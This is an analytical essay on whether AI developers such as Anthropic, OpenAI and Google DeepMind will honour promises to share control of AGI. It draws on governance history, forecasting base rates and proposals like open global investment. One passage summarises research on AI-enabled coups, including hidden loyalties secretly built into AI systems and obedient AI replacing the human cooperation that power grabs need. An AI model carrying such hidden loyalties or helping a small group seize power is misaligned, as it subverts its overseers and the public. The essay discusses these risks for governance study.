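The founders of the London AI company DeepMind tried to place their work under an independent structure after they had sold the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology but never publicly named the members.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that one idea was a legal structure normally used by nonprofits. The founders thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. But in April 2021, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that the talks had ended without Google's agreement. Instead, a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

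Money was probably a large part of the reason. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. An independent DeepMind would still have needed someone to pay for its research. Google would have had to either keep paying while giving up its say over the results, or let the lab find another backer, who might be a competitor.

DeepMind's founders also had little power to insist. They had sold their shares, so their main threat was to leave and take other researchers with them. They would have had the most bargaining power in 2014, when Google still needed their consent to buy the company. The founders of Ben & Jerry's got a written agreement before they sold, and their independent board lasted two decades.

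Google tightened its control in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis runs the combined business, Google DeepMind, but answers to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin still have about half the votes. DeepMind's founders were willing to share control of AGI, but the people with the authority to make that decision were unwilling.

The table compares the main developers as of early December 2026.

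| Developer | Who holds control | Is a transfer promised? | What triggers it? | Who receives control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust elects most directors, and the founders decide most other votes | Yes, of the founders' votes | Fewer than three founders in the holding company for 90 days | Ordinary shareholders, while the Trust keeps its board majority |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit appoints the directors, but almost the same people sit on both boards | Only in general terms, apart from a pledge to help a rival | For the pledge, a suitable rival coming close to AGI | No named public body; the rival would receive help |
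| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | None announced | – | – |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | None in force | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Page and Brin have about half the votes | No; Google rejected DeepMind's request | – | – |

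## What the record predicts about AGI promises

AI developers' promises to share control of AGI are too new to have a record, so a forecast has to rely on the record of similar cases. In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a school textbook, and his team expected to finish in about two years. He asked one member, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

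This method, called reference-class forecasting, starts from a base rate, so the result depends heavily on which cases one counts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83.3%. A forecaster who used these companies as the reference class might expect AI developers to do about half of what they promise. Dictators retire voluntarily at a rate of about 1% a year, so a forecaster who used them instead would expect developers to do almost none of it.

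The AI companies are the group whose behavior we want to predict, but none of their eight commitments asked them to give up control. They scored an average of only 17% on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. Founders and rulers had to decide whether to give up control, which is much closer to the choice about sharing AGI. Their record differs so much between enforced and unenforced promises that it makes more sense to treat the two as separate classes.

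### An illustrative estimate

If a developer has promised to place AGI under a broader institution, how likely is it to do so within ten years of building AGI?

If the promise is a binding rule, we can start by estimating its chance of being kept from the share of presidents who leave when they reach their term limit, which is roughly 80%. Among leaders who took office in a democracy, the figure was 91%. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of presidents tried to stay. If two-thirds of them succeeded, as in the full sample, about 67% of presidents left. These figures count presidents who wanted to stay but failed as having left, which is appropriate because a binding rule is supposed to work on unwilling people.

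If nobody can enforce the promise, we can start from the rate at which dictators and founders of dual-class companies gave up control, which was about 1% a year for both groups, or 10% over ten years. The stricter count of dictators gives 2%. Most of these people never promised to leave, and those who do promise may be more likely to leave. If they were three times as likely to leave each year, the ten-year figure would be 26%.

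The second adjustment is for who receives control. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, so power usually stayed with the same group. The table uses 45% as the low figure, and the 70% and 90% figures are guesses for places with stronger institutions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder leaves under a binding rule | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| Holder leaves after an unenforced promise | 2% | 10% | 26% |
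| Control then passes to a broader institution | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| Binding rule, overall | 30% | 56% | 82% |
| Unenforced promise, overall | 1% | 7% | 24% |

A real promise may fall between the two classes, because a rule that binds a company today may not bind it once it has AGI. If the rule has a 20% chance of still holding then, the middle figures give 0.2 × 56% + 0.8 × 7%, or about 17%. If it has an 80% chance, they give about 46%.

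This calculation illustrates the method, and the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the gap between the two classes is large enough that whether someone can still enforce the promise probably matters more than anything else, including the developer's sincerity.

### Why AGI could make control harder to give up

Control of AGI could be worth far more to its holder than control of an ordinary company. Quartz reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". The record fits the concern that higher stakes make holders less willing to give up control, since the United States gave up the internet's root zone but kept its atomic bombs.

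But larger benefits do not by themselves rule out a deal. The hypothetical founder's fellow shareholders could afford to buy her out because they stood to gain more than she would lose, and they could still do so if both amounts were a thousand times larger. The deal would fail only if nobody could make the shareholders keep their side of it, or if she valued deciding for herself more than any payment.

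AGI could also free its holder from depending on other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could replace them. They describe three dangers. A leader could deploy AI systems loyal only to him, someone could secretly build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself.

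The history of rulers strongly supports this argument. Pinochet left after other commanders refused to back him, eight legislators from the ruling party helped save Malawi's term limit, and regime insiders removed 68% of the dictators in Svolik's data. An obedient AI workforce would not refuse in this way. The evidence from companies is more mixed, because OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to bring Sam Altman back. Developers still need their researchers, though perhaps not for long. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

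The third danger is that nobody will be strong enough to enforce a promise once a developer has AGI. Outside enforcement is already weak. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 developers and gave nine of them 10% or less for oversight by a board risk committee. Chief executives usually kept a lot of discretion over whether to go ahead. Anthropic was the only developer with a clear oversight body outside its board, but *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that no outside body can legally enforce the company's self-imposed policy for managing the risks of more capable models.

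Governments could fill this gap, but they may be too slow. Amodei describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Still, two state attorneys general made OpenAI accept 20 conditions in 2025, so enforcement is possible now. Whether it remains possible depends on how much power AGI gives its holder. A very rich company still needs courts to protect its property and electricity to run its computers. But if AGI let the company defeat or capture the state, it would be in the position of Acemoglu's dictator, and no contract could bind it.

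### Why AGI could make sharing easier

AGI might create so much wealth that its owner could share generously and barely notice. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) imagines someone who owns 1,000 galaxies. If that person gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems.

The record suggests that a vastly wealthy founder would find it easier to give away wealth than control. The Chouinards and Anthropic's founders, for example, chose to part with wealth but keep control. Bostrom also accepts that some people want to have more than others do, and no amount of wealth can satisfy all of them. A founder's vast wealth is therefore a good reason to expect large gifts, but it gives little reason to expect her to let others overrule her.

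Fear of losing to a rival is a better reason to share control. Suppose five equally matched developers are racing, the winner will control everything, and each values a share of control at the square root of its percentage. Full control is then worth 10, and a fifth is worth about 4.5. A 20% chance of full control is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so all five would prefer a guaranteed fifth. But once one of them has won, it gets 10 by keeping everything and about 4.5 by honoring the deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this argument about the United States and China, and concludes that a binding agreement has to come before anyone knows who will win.

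Sharing the gains from AGI could also make the race to build it safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a developer that expects to get nothing for coming second releases AGI early, even when it would be wiser to keep testing. In the model, this incentive to rush disappears if rivals split the gains equally. The paper suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute extraordinary profits from AGI. Such a clause would share money, but the winner could still make all the decisions.

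Rivals have found it hard to make agreements like this. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the two countries let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites after a 1987 treaty. By then both had large arsenals, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. This suggests that an agreement is more likely while several developers have similar capabilities than after one has pulled far ahead.

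Governments could also force a developer to share control. The American government can block a product, restrict who may buy it or order a company to prioritize government contracts. In 1948 the Soviet occupation authorities went further and took the Zeiss works in Jena from the foundation that owned it. A forced transfer can succeed whatever the developer intends, so it provides little evidence about promises. It may also concentrate control. Bostrom points out that a project owned by the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's population, and that few members of Congress knew about the project that built the atomic bomb. Harry Truman did not know about it while he was vice president.

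### Do the developers' own requests count?

In 2026, several developers asked for outside restraint. In April, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that democratic processes, not laboratories alone, should settle the key decisions about AI. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and gave outside evaluators permanent access to his company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman promised to take the same step, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

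In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company. He also wanted speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

These requests are some evidence that the developers are sincere, because restraint would cost them money. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But most of the requests would take effect only if governments or rivals acted too, so a developer can say it will accept limits and remain free of them until the others agree.

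The American government did not seem eager to help. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause." It also cites Alex Bores, a New York legislator who accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI publicly asked for restraint while resisting a concrete version of it.

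The requests are also mostly about speed and safety. An evaluator working inside Anthropic can learn more and warn earlier, but cannot remove a director or stop a release. Constantin notes that OpenAI's November proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what the penalty for breaking the rules would be. A better sign that a developer is willing to share control would be its support for a specific law that let someone else overrule it.

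Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that developers don't need to wait for each other. They examined fifty older ways of holding powerful people to account, such as sports referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule. As a modest first step, they propose that each developer publish who inside it can stop a system, who outside it checks that decision, and how it will keep up when AI builds AI faster than people can check the work.

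Most of the pressure to share control comes before anyone has AGI, while developers still fear losing the race and governments can still overrule them. The temptation to keep control grows afterward. A promise to share control is therefore much more likely to be kept if it becomes binding before AGI exists, even if the transfer happens later.

### What makes a promise credible

An outsider should decide when the promise takes effect. The Commerce Department itself judged whether ICANN was ready, and it finished the handover 16 years late. "When AGI arrives" is an especially weak trigger if the developer decides what counts as AGI. A fixed date is harder to dispute, although nobody knows which date would be right.

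The holder should also be unable to change the terms alone. The Trade Desk extended its founder's control in 2025 without the separate approval of its independent shareholders. Altman reserves the right to revise OpenAI's principles, promising only to be open about the changes. Reserving that right is reasonable in a statement of values but would be a serious flaw in a promise to hand over control.

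The body receiving control should exist before the transfer, as ICANN did but the Baruch Plan's atomic authority did not. For AGI, the natural recipient may not exist yet. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that no democratic body has the authority to decide which principles should govern how AI behaves, so companies decide by default. A developer could help create such a body now and give it small powers first. This would also show whether the developer accepts decisions it dislikes.

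The former holder should not be able to reverse the transfer, though others can still have the power to correct mistakes. ICANN's user communities can dismiss its board, for example, but the Commerce Department cannot simply take back its old role. With AGI, a legal transfer might not be enough if the developer kept a copy of the system or was the only one able to run it.

Finally, the people who give up control need to be safe afterward. Courts already protect a founder's shares, but a developer who, like Musk, fears what others would do with the technology may also need limits on the new institution's power.

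The table checks four existing commitments against these features.

| Feature | OpenAI's pledge to help a rival | OpenAI Foundation's powers | Anthropic's Trust | End of Anthropic founders' extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider judges the trigger | No, OpenAI does | Partly, through the attorneys general | Yes in effect, since the trigger was time and fundraising | No judgment needed, but founders can delay it by staying |
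| Holder cannot change the terms | No clear protection | Partly, since the attorneys general get notice of some changes | Partly, since founders and employees together may be able to | Partly, since the board must propose changes |
| Recipient already exists | Only if a rival qualifies | Yes, but with nearly the same directors as the company | Yes | Yes, the ordinary shareholders |
| Holder cannot reverse the transfer | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably |
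| Holder is safe afterward | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

Anthropic's Trust comes closest to a binding transfer, although outsiders still do not know how hard it would be to abolish. OpenAI's pledge to help a rival resembles an unenforced promise, so the lower range in the estimate fits it better. None of the four commitments would give control of AGI to a publicly elected body.

A well-written commitment may still fail in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that an untested power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact." By that standard, OpenAI's safety committee has some evidence in its favor, since its chair says it has delayed models. Anthropic's Trust has never publicly opposed the founders, which could mean that they agree or that the Trust is unwilling to challenge them.

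### Do self-appointed guardians fail?

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are repeating the experiment that failed at Ben & Jerry's. They think the risk of another failure can explain why Anthropic let a large majority of stockholders override its Trust, a power they call a "kill switch".

One failure is weak evidence for a general rule. Suppose we start by treating every failure rate for such guardians, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. The first case then has a 50% chance of failing. After one failure, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next case fails at (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%. That is concerning, but it leaves a one-in-three chance of success. Ben & Jerry's is also hard to classify, since its board stayed independent for two decades before it lost.

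Investors could use the kill switch against guardians who pursue the mission well but at the expense of profit. Fried and Reiter are right that guardians need someone to hold them to account, but investors are a strange choice if the aim is to share control of AGI with the public. A court or an elected body could remove guardians who abandoned the mission, and it would have no financial reason to remove those who kept to it.

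### Can one careful developer contain AGI?

*Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* concludes that such governance cannot control AGI. Its model makes generous assumptions: the dangers are real, safe AGI products are possible, and some funders will give up profit to support them. Even then, the organization they fund cannot prevent the harm from unrestricted products that ordinary companies sell.

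Suppose an unrestricted AGI product is worth $100 a year to each user, a safe one is worth $70, and each costs $20 to supply. The company selling the unrestricted product can cut its price to $20, leaving each user $80 better off. To match that, the safe product's developer would have to give it away and pay each user $10. It would lose $30 a year on each user, or $30 billion a year with a billion users. Its rivals expect it to give up, so they build the unrestricted product anyway. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the paper's argument that competing this way costs too much to be a believable threat.

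If this is right, a developer could keep its promise and still fail to place AGI under a broader institution, because it would have given up control of only one company and the others could carry on as before. This is a good argument for rules that cover every developer. It is a weaker argument against promises by single developers, because a government could ban the unrestricted product, and the careful developer could make that ban easier to pass by showing that a safe version works.

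Amodei offers another reply, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people choose to work there because of it, and other companies copy the practice to compete for those people. Soon after Anthropic let in outside evaluators, for example, OpenAI promised to do the same. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession than giving up control, and no major rival has copied Anthropic's Trust.

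### Spreading ownership through open investment

Under Bostrom's proposal, open global investment, people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The companies would still have to follow the law, but the host government would promise not to seize them or tax away their profits. To make that promise harder to break, a company could put data centers in several countries. It could also give foreign governments digital keys, so the data centers would shut down unless enough of those governments kept approving their operation.

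Bostrom thinks this is more likely to happen than a new international body, because it uses property law that already works and gives powerful people a reason to support it. He also argues that it would be less unequal than nationalization, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. An AGI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

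Both numbers are close to complete inequality, and the first measures who owns shares rather than who controls companies. Bostrom suggests, for illustration, that some founders' shares could carry 1,000 votes each while ordinary shares carry one. A founder who held one such share in every 100, with the rest ordinary, would have 1,000 of 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but his model does not require it.

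Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was a partial test of open investment. It gave public shareholders a claim on the company's profits but very little control. Open investment would transfer control only if founders also gave up their extra votes, which they have rarely done.

Other critics object that the proposal would reward founders and early investors who, in their view, made the world more dangerous by racing to build AGI. Bostrom has replied that governments could still tax enormous gains more heavily without confiscating them. He also admits that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, though he thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

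The protection against seizure may be the proposal's greatest weakness as a way to enforce promises to share control, because it would take away the government's strongest threat against a company that broke one. The protection would make investors safer from a greedy or hostile government, and Bostrom would still let the government block dangerous products. A better version might protect shareholders' money while letting a court transfer their votes if the company broke its commitments.
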